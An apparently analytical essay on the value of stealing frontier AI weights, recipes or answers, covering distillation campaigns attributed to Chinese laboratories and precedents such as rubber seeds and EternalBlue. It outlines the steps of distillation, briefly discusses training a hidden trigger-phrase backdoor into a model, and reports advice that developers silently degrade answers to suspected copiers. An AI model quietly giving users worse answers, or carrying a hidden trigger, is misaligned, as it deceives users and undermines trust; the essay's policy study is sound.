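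Still, a short gap makes theft much less attractive. If someone had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out and had it running two weeks later, Raschka's figures imply that the thief would have had only 50 days' advantage before an equally good free model arrived. A thief who stole it a month later and also took two weeks to get it running would have had less than three weeks.

### Time at the top and the price of old capabilities

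Leading models also replace one another quickly. By Epoch AI's scores and release dates, six models held the top position in turn between August 2025 and April 2026, for an average of about six weeks each. GPT-5 led for 103 days, while GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each led for 14. Many of the score differences were within the margin of error, so the exact order is uncertain. The autumn of 2026 was similar. *The Epoch Brief* reported on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and by 11 November it had reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

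A thief loses little when a stolen model is no longer the best, because it may still be better for months than any free model. Falling behind matters more to a state that wants to overtake the victim, since the victim may have a better model before the state has finished installing the stolen one.

Falling prices can also make a stolen model obsolete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs closed models with later open-weight models that did about equally well on short hacking tasks. It gives the cost per task for the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

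| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Months later | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | $6.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 45 in one pair and only 2.5 in the other, so two pairs are not enough to establish a rate. These are the developers' advertised prices, which may include a profit that a thief would not have to pay. In a broader comparison in April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that open-weight models cost between a sixth and half as much as leading closed models of comparable quality.

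If a new free model needs fewer chips for the same work, a thief who is short of chips has a reason to switch to it from the stolen one. Some old capabilities eventually need hardly any hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Models that nobody else can use

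The published gaps between closed and free models start from the day the closed model becomes available, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and free models take another four months to catch up. A thief who steals the model on the first day of internal use and needs two weeks to install it has an advantage for six and a half months, compared with three and a half for one who steals it on release day.

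Outsiders rarely know how long a company has had a model before releasing it. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that the true gap may be larger than their figures because of unreleased models. During those extra months, a stolen model could also speed up the thief's own research.

The victim can sometimes reduce the damage by releasing the model early. Banerjee expects a company to do this if the thief starts selling access. That would remove most of the thief's commercial advantage, but it would not prevent secret uses such as espionage.

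Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long such an advantage can last. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also had strong cyberattack abilities. Mantell and Stewart's hacking scores put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had at least four and a half months before a free model came close.

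### Dangers that do not age

Some dangers of a stolen model depend on whether it has passed a fixed level of capability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen could still do so after ten better models had come out. Khan's centrifuges likewise enriched uranium no matter how good anyone else's were. The case for a short useful life therefore holds only where a stolen model has to be better than the alternatives to be valuable.

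An AI model could remain useful to criminal hackers for a long time, even if it ranked far below the frontier. Firefox's developers, for example, publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. In a controlled test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Later releases may leave similar openings for the same model to exploit.

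This objection is right about how long the danger lasts, but a theft adds to the danger only until other people can get the same capability without stealing it. Since GLM-5.3 is free, stealing a closed model no better at hacking would now add little danger. For dangers of this kind, the lead in the formula should be the time until a free model reaches the dangerous level of capability or defenders make that level useless, whichever comes first.

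Even a few months' lead can matter a great deal. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief with the weights could have looked for the same vulnerabilities before they were fixed, and repairing the software later would not have recovered any files stolen through them.

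Defenders are still trying to catch up with the cyber risks of AI. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the moment those risks started to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairs. Repairs can make an old model less dangerous by removing easy targets, but nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a new pathogen as quickly.

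Judging when a free model has become dangerous can be hard. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release that month, completed it once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Succeeding against a real company would be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

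The objection is most serious if free models never reach that level. Developers might keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the models they publish, or governments might forbid them to publish the most capable ones. A stolen model could then remain the only one of its kind outside its developer's control for years. There is little sign of such restraint so far. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in its comparison.

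### One copy or a steady supply

A single theft of weights gives the thief a snapshot of what the victim could do at the time. A spy who stays inside the company can keep reporting new insights as its researchers have them.

Suppose a laboratory's methods are a year behind the victim's. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, it needs about 2.8 times as much computing power to train an equally good model. If a spy reports everything important and the laboratory applies each report within two months, the factor falls to 2^(2/8), or about 1.2, and stays there for as long as the spy remains in place. A single stolen recipe could close the whole gap once adopted, but the gap would reopen if the victim's researchers kept making faster progress.

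A real spy would see only part of the work, particularly in a company that divides its secrets among separate teams, but can explain a confusing document or report which experiments failed. A spy may also be able to pass on each new report in a conversation, whereas stealing each new model requires another transfer of terabytes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

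A company that catches a spy can stop the reports but cannot take back stolen weights. If a spy has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, the reports continue for 20 months on average, far longer than stolen weights stay useful in any row of the table of gaps.

A hacker who stays hidden in the company's network might also copy one model after another, so stealing weights does not have to be a one-off gain. A laboratory could combine the two kinds of theft. If its spy supplied new post-training methods, the laboratory could apply them to the stolen weights and keep an old model competitive for longer.

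## Copying a model through its answers

A laboratory can also learn from a rival without a spy or a break-in, by asking the rival's model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. It doesn't obtain the weights or the recipe this way. American agencies have publicly accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, but they have accused no one of stealing a frontier model's weights.

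### How the copy learns

Distillation takes four steps.

1. The copier picks a skill that its own model lacks, such as repairing faulty programs, and prepares a large set of questions that call for it.
2. It sends the questions to the stronger model and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance programs that fail a test.
4. It trains its own model to give the remaining answers to the same questions.

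The last step works much like ordinary training. The training algorithm gives the copier's model a question and the first part of the stronger model's answer, then adjusts the weights to make the next token of that answer more likely. An answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such corrections. Training reduces the same error L that a thief could use to check a reconstructed architecture, but N now counts only the tokens in the collected answers.

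Without copying another model's answers, a developer would have to pay skilled people to write good ones, as OpenAI did for its RLHF work in 2022. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that China has few companies that supply such expert data, which may be one reason its laboratories copy answers instead. Distillation is also an ordinary, legitimate technique. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do the same.

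The stronger model can also grade the copier's model during reinforcement learning. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a program rewritten in another language still has all its features takes a very capable grader. Because the copier's model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the grader's answers, it could in principle become better than the grader at some tasks.

A copy made by imitation is incomplete. It learns only from the answers to the questions the copier asked, and everything else it can do comes from its own earlier training. Many American developers also hide their reasoning models' intermediate steps from customers, so the copy may have only final answers to learn from.

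### The American accusations

In February 2026, three American companies publicly described attempts to copy their models through their answers. On 12 February OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Google described a single campaign of about 100,000 questions to its Gemini model, as Lawfare noted. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, was the most detailed of the three. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to individual researchers.

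The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. But Kratsios wrote that copies made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports the rest of the complaint, that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

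On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI alleged in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The table lists their allegations alongside Anthropic's February counts.

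| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | When | Its own models | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and Grok 4 | Since late 2024 | R1, V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 18, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Since mid-2025 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Several versions of Claude, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Qwen | No February count |
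| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Late 2025 | M2 | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | No February count |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | Not specified | No February count |

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

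The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The criticism is fair, but the dates in the advisory make it hard to apply. Of the twelve American models on DeepSeek's list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version were available before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so their answers could only have gone into later versions. If DeepSeek used distillation for the original V3, it probably distilled OpenAI's models.

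It is also unclear how much the missing cost would add. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, a figure that CNAS cites. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for the output of its mid-priced models in 2025, they would have cost between $2.3 million and $6 million. DeepSeek made fewer than 1 per cent of the exchanges, which would have cost it less than $60,000 if they were of average length. The agencies may have meant the cost of producing such data independently, which could be far higher, but they gave no figure.

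### The Chinese response

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" and said China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies had answered requests for comment.

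Some people in the Chinese industry have been less categorical. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread.

Another defence accepts that Chinese companies distil American models but denies that this is theft. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". Klaassen's *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) accuses Washington of a double standard for defending American laboratories that train on other people's writing while objecting when Chinese laboratories train on American models' answers. The charge has some force, because several American developers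 face lawsuits over their use of other people's writing. But it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid what it says the three laboratories did.

The law is also unsettled. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that nobody has established whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. A prosecutor might find it easier to charge the copiers with gaining access by fraud.

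### Closer to reverse engineering than to spying

A company that takes apart a rival's engine to build its own version needs a factory, engineers and some experience with engines. Similarly, a company that copies a model through distillation needs chips for training, staff who know which questions to ask, and a base model good enough to learn from the answers. Just Security notes that the gain probably depends on how well a laboratory can integrate the data into its own training. All six accused companies had this absorptive capacity, because each already built its own models.

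The copier needs some chips, but not many. Suppose it takes an open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains that model on 400 billion tokens of answers, the top of Lambert's range. By the formula 6ND, this takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 250 chips would finish in 28 days. A thief with only a stolen pretraining recipe would need 5.7 years on the same chips to train such a model from scratch.

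Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit it. CNAS points out that distillation also reduces the number of chips the copier needs, because the American company's computers produce the answers. Both are right, but the calculation suggests that chip shortages would hold back a copier less than they would a laboratory that trains everything itself. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which would increase the computing the copier needs.

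A company that takes apart a rival's engine can study only the version it bought, but a company that distils a rival's AI model can switch to each new version as it is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillation can therefore provide a steady supply of information, as a well-placed spy can, but the information consists of examples of what the rival's model does, not explanations of how the rival built it.

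Unlike an engine maker, the seller can also change the product for a particular customer. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copier learns less. The Next Web observed that a company that suspects the wrong customer would be giving an innocent one worse answers without saying so.

It is harder to establish how much the copiers gained than how much they took. The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of the companies' development strategy. But scale is evidence only of how much the companies expected to gain. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published before the advisory, found that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

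CNAS makes the best case that the gains are large. It argues that the volume of answers far exceeds what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert's range averages 50 to 130 billion tokens for each of the three laboratories, but DeepSeek's share was much smaller. Its exchanges with Claude come to perhaps 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, a useful but not overwhelming addition to a data set of 6.4 billion. CNAS also reasons that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble for nothing. This is persuasive, but it is little help in judging the size of the benefit.

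A proper test of how much the copied answers help would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without them, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the base model and the data. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming, where answers are easy to copy, but CNAS admits that this may be because their developers worked hardest on the most profitable skills.

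Kratsios's claim that copies fall short of the original fits the few available measurements. Kimi K3, for example, did much worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking test. That gap may not last, since by December the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of that progress came from Claude's answers and how much from Moonshot's own research.

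### Why the known cases involve answers and not weights

By 5 December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The known leaks of weights, such as those of LLaMA and Miqu, involved smaller models and no known state. The insiders convicted in American courts had taken know-how rather than weights.

This limits what the record can show about premise 4, which holds that past thefts are a good guide to stolen recipes but a poor guide to stolen weights. The distillation campaigns resemble the older cases in that skilled, well-equipped companies made gains that were probably real but incomplete. The campaigns don't show how much a state would gain from a frontier model's weights, though they might show something about what thieves prefer, depending on why the companies took answers.

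One possible reason is that the weights were too well guarded. CNAS says that American companies have invested heavily in protecting weights and that distillation goes around those defences. But on 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, each of which is meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the third level is meant to stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in August Anthropic had said that state attackers using previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards and that no frontier developer could stop them.

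Good defences could therefore explain why a company like MiniMax didn't steal weights, but not why a Chinese intelligence agency wouldn't. The accused are companies, and the three agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying the government ordered them. A company's choice of method is poor evidence of what its government's hackers can do or have tried.

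Low prices and low legal risk better explain the companies' behaviour. A few million dollars is very little for a large AI developer, and until now the legal risk has been small. Just Security describes the expected cost to the copiers as near zero. A company that broke into a rival's data centre would risk criminal charges against its staff and much harsher sanctions. It would also struggle to use the stolen weights openly, because customers or the victim might recognise the model, whereas a distilled model is the company's own and can be sold publicly.

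If price is the main reason, preventing distillation could make weights more tempting to steal. Chinese laboratories that could no longer copy answers would have to find another way to keep up. Their open-weight models might also fall further behind, and a stolen closed model would then stay ahead of the free alternatives for longer.

Someone may also have stolen weights without the public finding out. Distillation is unusually easy to notice, because every question passes through the victim's computers and the victim can search its records for patterns. A thief who copies the weights file, however, leaves the original in place and can run the copy in private. The victim may never notice, and one that does may prefer to tell only the government. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a presidential memorandum directed defence and intelligence officials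 to help companies protect frontier models against both theft and replication. The government evidently considers theft a real danger, but the memorandum is not evidence that one has happened.

The less often such thefts become public, the less reassuring the absence of reports is. Suppose someone, before checking for reports, put the chance that a state had stolen frontier weights at 30 per cent. Finding none would lower that chance to about 8 per cent if four in five such thefts became public, but only to about 26 per cent if one in five did. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, but a state that wanted to use a stolen model for espionage would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

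## Earlier thefts of things that worked at once

No one has confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, so evidence about the effects of such a theft has to come from older cases. Some thieves took plants that could multiply, a codebook they could use the same week, and hacking tools that ran on ordinary computers. These cases may be a better guide to weights than thefts of designs, from which thieves gained slowly, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Premise 4, that older cases are a poor guide, is based only on thefts of designs.

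Five questions help to compare them with a theft of weights:

- Does the stolen thing work on arrival, by the test for direct executability?
- Are further copies free?
- What must the thief add?
- Can the owner cancel it, meaning make the stolen copy useless after the theft?
- Can it make its own successor?

### Rubber trees from Brazil

Until about 1900, Brazil sold almost 90 per cent of the world's rubber, which workers collected from wild trees in the Amazon. In June 1876 Henry Wickham, an English adventurer, delivered 70,000 seeds of the best rubber tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*, to Kew Gardens in London. Frank and Musacchio call this smuggling in *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930*. Brazil had no law against exporting the seeds, but Wickham needed a licence and got it under false pretences.

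Most of the seeds were useless by the time Kew planted them. *Analysis of Genetic Diversity and Resistance to Foliar Pathogens Based on Genotyping-by-Sequencing* (Roy, Goonetilleke and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 2,700 germinated. Kew sent 1,919 seedlings to Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), where 90 per cent survived. Only two of the 18 sent to Indonesia lived, and all 50 in the first shipment to Singapore died. All 22 plants in a later shipment survived.

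A rubber tree has to grow for six to eight years before it yields good rubber. According to Oxford University Herbaria, the British also did not know how to extract the rubber. Brazilian workers gouged the trunk with an axe, which scarred the bark and reduced later yields. Henry Ridley, who took over the Singapore Botanic Gardens in 1888, experimented with ways to tap the same tree for many years without harming it. He also had to persuade planters to grow rubber, and according to NParks, Singapore's parks agency, he pressed them so persistently that he earned the nickname "Mad Ridley".

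Commercial planting in Malaya began in 1895, 19 years after Wickham's delivery. In 1913 plantations produced 47,618 tons of rubber and Brazil 39,370, according to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*. By 1928 plantations produced 620,168 tons out of a world total of 649,674, or about 95 per cent.

The trees were easier to use than the 37 years between the theft and 1913 suggest. Frank and Musacchio write that plantations had been possible since the 1880s, but investors took little interest until the car industry began to need huge numbers of tyres. Growing the first trees and learning to tap them took perhaps 10 to 15 years, and much of the remaining delay was due to a lack of demand and capital.

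The thieves never had to go back for more seeds. Lock records in *Hevea Brasiliensis In Ceylon* that the trees in Ceylon's main nursery first flowered in 1881. In 1893 the nursery gave planters about 90,000 seeds, more than Wickham had brought out of Brazil, and it could supply similar numbers in later years. Growers in Ceylon and Singapore eventually shipped large amounts of seed back across the Atlantic to America and the West Indies.

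The new trees inherited the limits of the stolen stock. *Chromosome‐level wild Hevea brasiliensis genome provides new tools for genomic‐assisted breeding* traces most varieties experts now recommend in Southeast Asia to just nine founding trees. Breeders have greatly increased yields, but Roy and colleagues note that the high-yielding varieties are very susceptible to disease.

Britain and the Netherlands also got more out of the tree than Brazil had. Their Asian colonies had plenty of cheap labour, while workers in the Amazon were scarce and their food had to come from far away. Frank and Musacchio cite an estimate that investment per worker was £210 on the Asian plantations and £337 in Brazil, and that the Asian workers were potentially 80 per cent more productive. A leaf disease also ruined attempts at rubber plantations in the Amazon. The resources a thief has to supply can therefore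 be an advantage over the owner as well as a burden. A state that stole a model would have a similar advantage if it had more chips than the developer, though no state outside the United States seems to have that many at present.

### Tea from China

The theft of Chinese tea depended even more on skilled people. In 1848 the East India Company, which then governed much of India, hired the Scottish plant collector Robert Fortune to bring tea plants out of China. According to Butterworth's *The history of tea* (2015), Fortune shaved most of his head and wore Chinese clothes to enter areas closed to foreigners, and sent 20,000 plants to India on four ships. English Heritage's *FORTUNE, Robert (1812–1880)* gives 2,000 plants and 17,000 sprouting seeds, so Butterworth probably added the two and rounded up.

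Fortune also learned how the Chinese made tea. He found that green and black tea differed in how they were processed, though Europeans had thought they came from different plants. He did not expect his notes to be enough, so he brought six experienced tea makers to India to train local people, along with two workers in lead and a large supply of tools. India already had some Chinese tea makers, but Fortune thought they were so bad at the work that he advised the government to replace them.

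Growing the plants was difficult too. When Fortune toured the government's tea-growing districts in the Himalayas in 1851, he heard about villagers who had flooded their tea bushes, as they did their rice, and lost nearly all of them. They then planted a second batch just before the dry season, hardly watered it and lost most of it too. Elsewhere, growers had picked leaves too early. Fortune estimated that a well-tended eight-year-old bush could produce two or three pounds of tea a year, while one weakened by early picking might produce only two or three ounces. A grower who knew how to treat a stolen plant could get 16 times as much tea from it as one who didn't.

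The Company had tried before to acquire the skill and the plants together. Neal (2017) shows in *Opium and Migration* that between 1834 and 1839 the trading firm Jardine Matheson used its illegal opium network to get tea workers, plants and knowledge out of China for the Company's experimental plantations in Assam, in north-eastern India.

The stolen plants may not have made much difference. A native variety of tea already grew in Assam, and the botanist Nathaniel Wallich had confirmed in 1834 that it was real tea. Butterworth writes that Assam soon became a far more important source than Fortune's plants, though English Heritage credits Fortune with ending China's monopoly. By 1890 India supplied 90 per cent of the British market. The Chinese methods were probably worth more than the plants, because workers could use them on Assam's own tea.

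The thefts of rubber and tea plants are only partial precedents for the theft of model weights. A living plant is a finished product that contains the instructions for making more, but it needs land, labour, skill and years of growth before it makes money. A thief with the right code can get answers from a stolen model on the first day.

### A codebook from the American embassy in Rome

A stolen codebook benefits the thief much sooner. It lists the groups of letters or numbers that stand for words and phrases in secret messages. If a system scrambles the text instead, the recipient uses a cipher key to unscramble it. With either, the thief can read messages as soon as he intercepts them.

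In 1941 American military attachés around the world used a system named the Black Code after the colour of its binding. It consisted of a codebook and a set of tables for disguising the code groups a second time. That September, Italian agents stole it from the American embassy in Rome, using keys that an embassy employee, Loris Gherardi, had copied. They copied the documents and put them back, so the Americans noticed nothing and went on using the code.

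Italy gave its German ally some decoded messages, but not the full code. The messages helped German codebreakers, who were already working on the code, to break it themselves. They could then read the detailed reports on British forces and plans that Bonner Fellers, the American attaché in Egypt, was sending to Washington. The contents reached General Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German troops fighting the British in North Africa. Rommel lost this source when Fellers changed to a new code at the end of June 1942, about nine months after the burglary.

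A state needed little more than radio receivers and people who could read English to use the code. Copying the codebook cost no more than photographing it. In these respects the codebook was much like a weights file, and its thieves benefited about as quickly as thieves of weights would.

But a stolen codebook is useful against new messages only while the victim keeps using the code. Once the victim replaces it, the book is nearly worthless, although the thief can still read old messages he has recorded. Replacing a code used by embassies around the world takes work, but governments know how to do it, and many change their keys regularly in case someone has stolen one. A stolen model would keep working whether or not its developer still used it. The nearest equivalent of a codebook in AI is a stolen password for a developer's service, which the developer can cancel in minutes.

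### The NSA's hacking tools

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the Equation Group, which experts widely believe to be part of the NSA. The most important was EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take control of other computers on the same network. The NSA had known about the flaw for several years and had kept it secret so that it could use it.

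On 14 March 2017, Microsoft issued a patch, a free software fix, for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. The same leak included DoublePulsar, a tool that installed a hidden way back into a computer. Within a few weeks, attackers had put it on more than 200,000 machines.

On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, a program called WannaCry started to spread around the world. It used EternalBlue to move from one computer to the next, encrypted the files it found and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. It infected more than 300,000 computers in four days, and estimates of the losses run as high as $4 billion. The main suspect is a North Korean hacking group.

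A second attack, NotPetya, began on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. It hit ministries, banks and electricity companies in Ukraine, then spread to firms in many other countries. It combined EternalBlue with a modified version of Petya, an extortion program that had been circulating since March 2016. American and Ukrainian officials believe Russians made NotPetya.

Both groups still had to write or adapt a program and find a way to start the infection, but they skipped the hardest part, discovering the flaw in Windows and building a reliable exploit for it. They did not get the NSA's methods for finding new flaws from EternalBlue, just as a thief does not get the full training recipe from a weights file.

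The largest known damage came from people who had not stolen the tools. Once the Shadow Brokers had published the tools, anyone could copy and share them. A state that stole an AI model would probably try to keep it secret, but it could also lose control of the file through a leak, a sale or a second theft. The harm would then depend on what the least careful or most hostile holder did with it.

WannaCry spread using its victims' computers and cost its makers almost nothing to run, but a stolen frontier model runs only on expensive chips that the thief must buy or rent. A gang that could afford to use EternalBlue might therefore be unable to use a stolen model.

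### How the cases compare with weights

The next table sets the answers for the older cases beside those for a frontier model's weights.

| Stolen thing | Works on arrival? | Are copies free? | What must the thief add? | Can the owner cancel it? | Can it make its own successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber and tea plants | No, they take years to grow | No, but the plants multiply | Land, labour and skill in growing and processing | No | Yes, though better varieties need breeders |
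| Codebook or cipher key | Yes | Nearly | Intercepted messages and people to read them | Yes, by replacing it | No |
| Hacking tools | Yes | Yes | A program to do the damage, and unprotected targets | Partly, with a patch | No |
| Model weights | Yes, if the thief also has the code for the architecture | Yes | Chips and free serving software | No | Partly, with chips and skilled people |

Weights are most like the hacking tools. Both are files that a thief can copy perfectly, and people who could not have made them can use them. But weights are closer to the rubber trees in one respect, because the owner cannot disable either once it has left the country.

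The last column depends on what counts as a successor. A rubber tree's seeds grow into more rubber trees, and a thief can likewise copy a weights file. Breeders needed many years to produce a better tree, and producing a better model takes training. A capable model can do some of that work itself, which a tree can't, though the thief still needs chips and skilled people. EternalBlue doesn't help a thief find the next flaw.

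These cases weaken premise 4. Stolen designs typically brought slow, partial gains, and that experience is a poor guide to stolen weights. But thieves have also taken things that already worked, and some of those thefts produced results within weeks or months. A defender who looks only at the Manhattan Project will expect years of warning. Looking at EternalBlue would lead them to expect a few weeks at most, which fits the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu much better, since users were running both models within days.

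These four cases were chosen because they resemble weights, so they cannot show how often such thefts benefit the thief. Many stolen codebooks and hacking tools probably led to nothing and were left out of the histories. The cases do show that thieves have gained quickly from stealing finished things before. Weights seem to be new in combining a wide range of skills with being quick to use, free to copy and impossible for the owner to cancel.

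### Whether the owner can cancel a stolen asset

The owner of a stolen asset can make it useless if it depends on something that the owner or a friendly party still controls. The Black Code was useful only while Americans kept using it, and EternalBlue relied on a flaw in Windows that Microsoft could fix. A stolen model needs chips, electricity and free software, none of which its developer controls.

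Even a partial remedy can take a long time to work. Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did, but both attacks succeeded because many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to enter others on the same network, including some with the patch. Still, the patch protected each computer that received it from EternalBlue itself, and the tool became less useful every month.

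EternalBlue exploited one flaw, so one patch could stop it. A model that is good at hacking can search for another flaw after defenders fix the first. It can also write propaganda or help with weapons research, which software updates can't prevent.

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had been "irreversibly leaked". *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's catalogue of AI risks, makes the same point about models published deliberately. Once the weights are out, the developer can't withdraw the model or correct a fault in other people's copies.

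A developer has a few weaker options. It can ask websites to remove public copies, which makes the file harder to find but doesn't affect private copies. If the thief is running the model on rented chips, the developer can ask the cloud company to close the account, but the thief can load the same file somewhere else. The developer could also train a hidden weakness into the model before a theft, so that a certain phrase would make it fail. But the developer's own copy would have the same weakness, and the phrase would work only if someone could get it into the thief's private system. The thief might also remove the weakness with further training.

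The other remedy is to make the stolen copy matter less. Brazil could not get its rubber trees back, so its only hope was to produce rubber more cheaply than the plantations. Frank and Musacchio explain that this would have required much lower wages, as well as new transport and farms deep in the Amazon, at a time when coffee and industry offered Brazil better prospects. An AI developer has a better chance because it can release a stronger model within months, though the stolen copy keeps all its abilities.

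Stolen know-how is no easier to take back than stolen weights, because nobody can make a rival's engineers forget a method. But unlike with weights, the thief still has to do something visible or expensive to use it, which gives the victim's government time to respond. For example, the government could press chip factories to refuse orders based on a stolen design, or limit the chips available for a training run. With distillation, the developer can close the copier's accounts to cut off new answers, although the copier keeps the answers it already has.

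### The closest precedent for each asset

No single earlier theft is a precedent for stealing everything an AI developer owns. The table below omits the codebook because each of the six assets has a closer precedent.

| AI asset | Closest precedent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The NSA's hacking tools, which strangers put to use within weeks | No patch blunts a stolen model, and running one takes expensive chips. |
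| Training recipe | The plutonium bomb design that Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project | A rival laboratory may already own the chips it needs, whereas the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors. |
| Chip design | The data on American military aircraft that Chinese hackers stole | A chip designer can pay an outside factory to make the product, if one will accept the order, but a state has to build its own fighter. |
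| Training data | Fortune's tea plants, which mattered less because India had tea of its own | Data needs no time to grow, and some of it, such as answers written by paid experts, may have no free equivalent. |
| Answers | A rival's engine that a company buys and takes apart | A developer can change or refuse its answers to a customer it suspects, but an engine maker cannot alter an engine it has already sold. |
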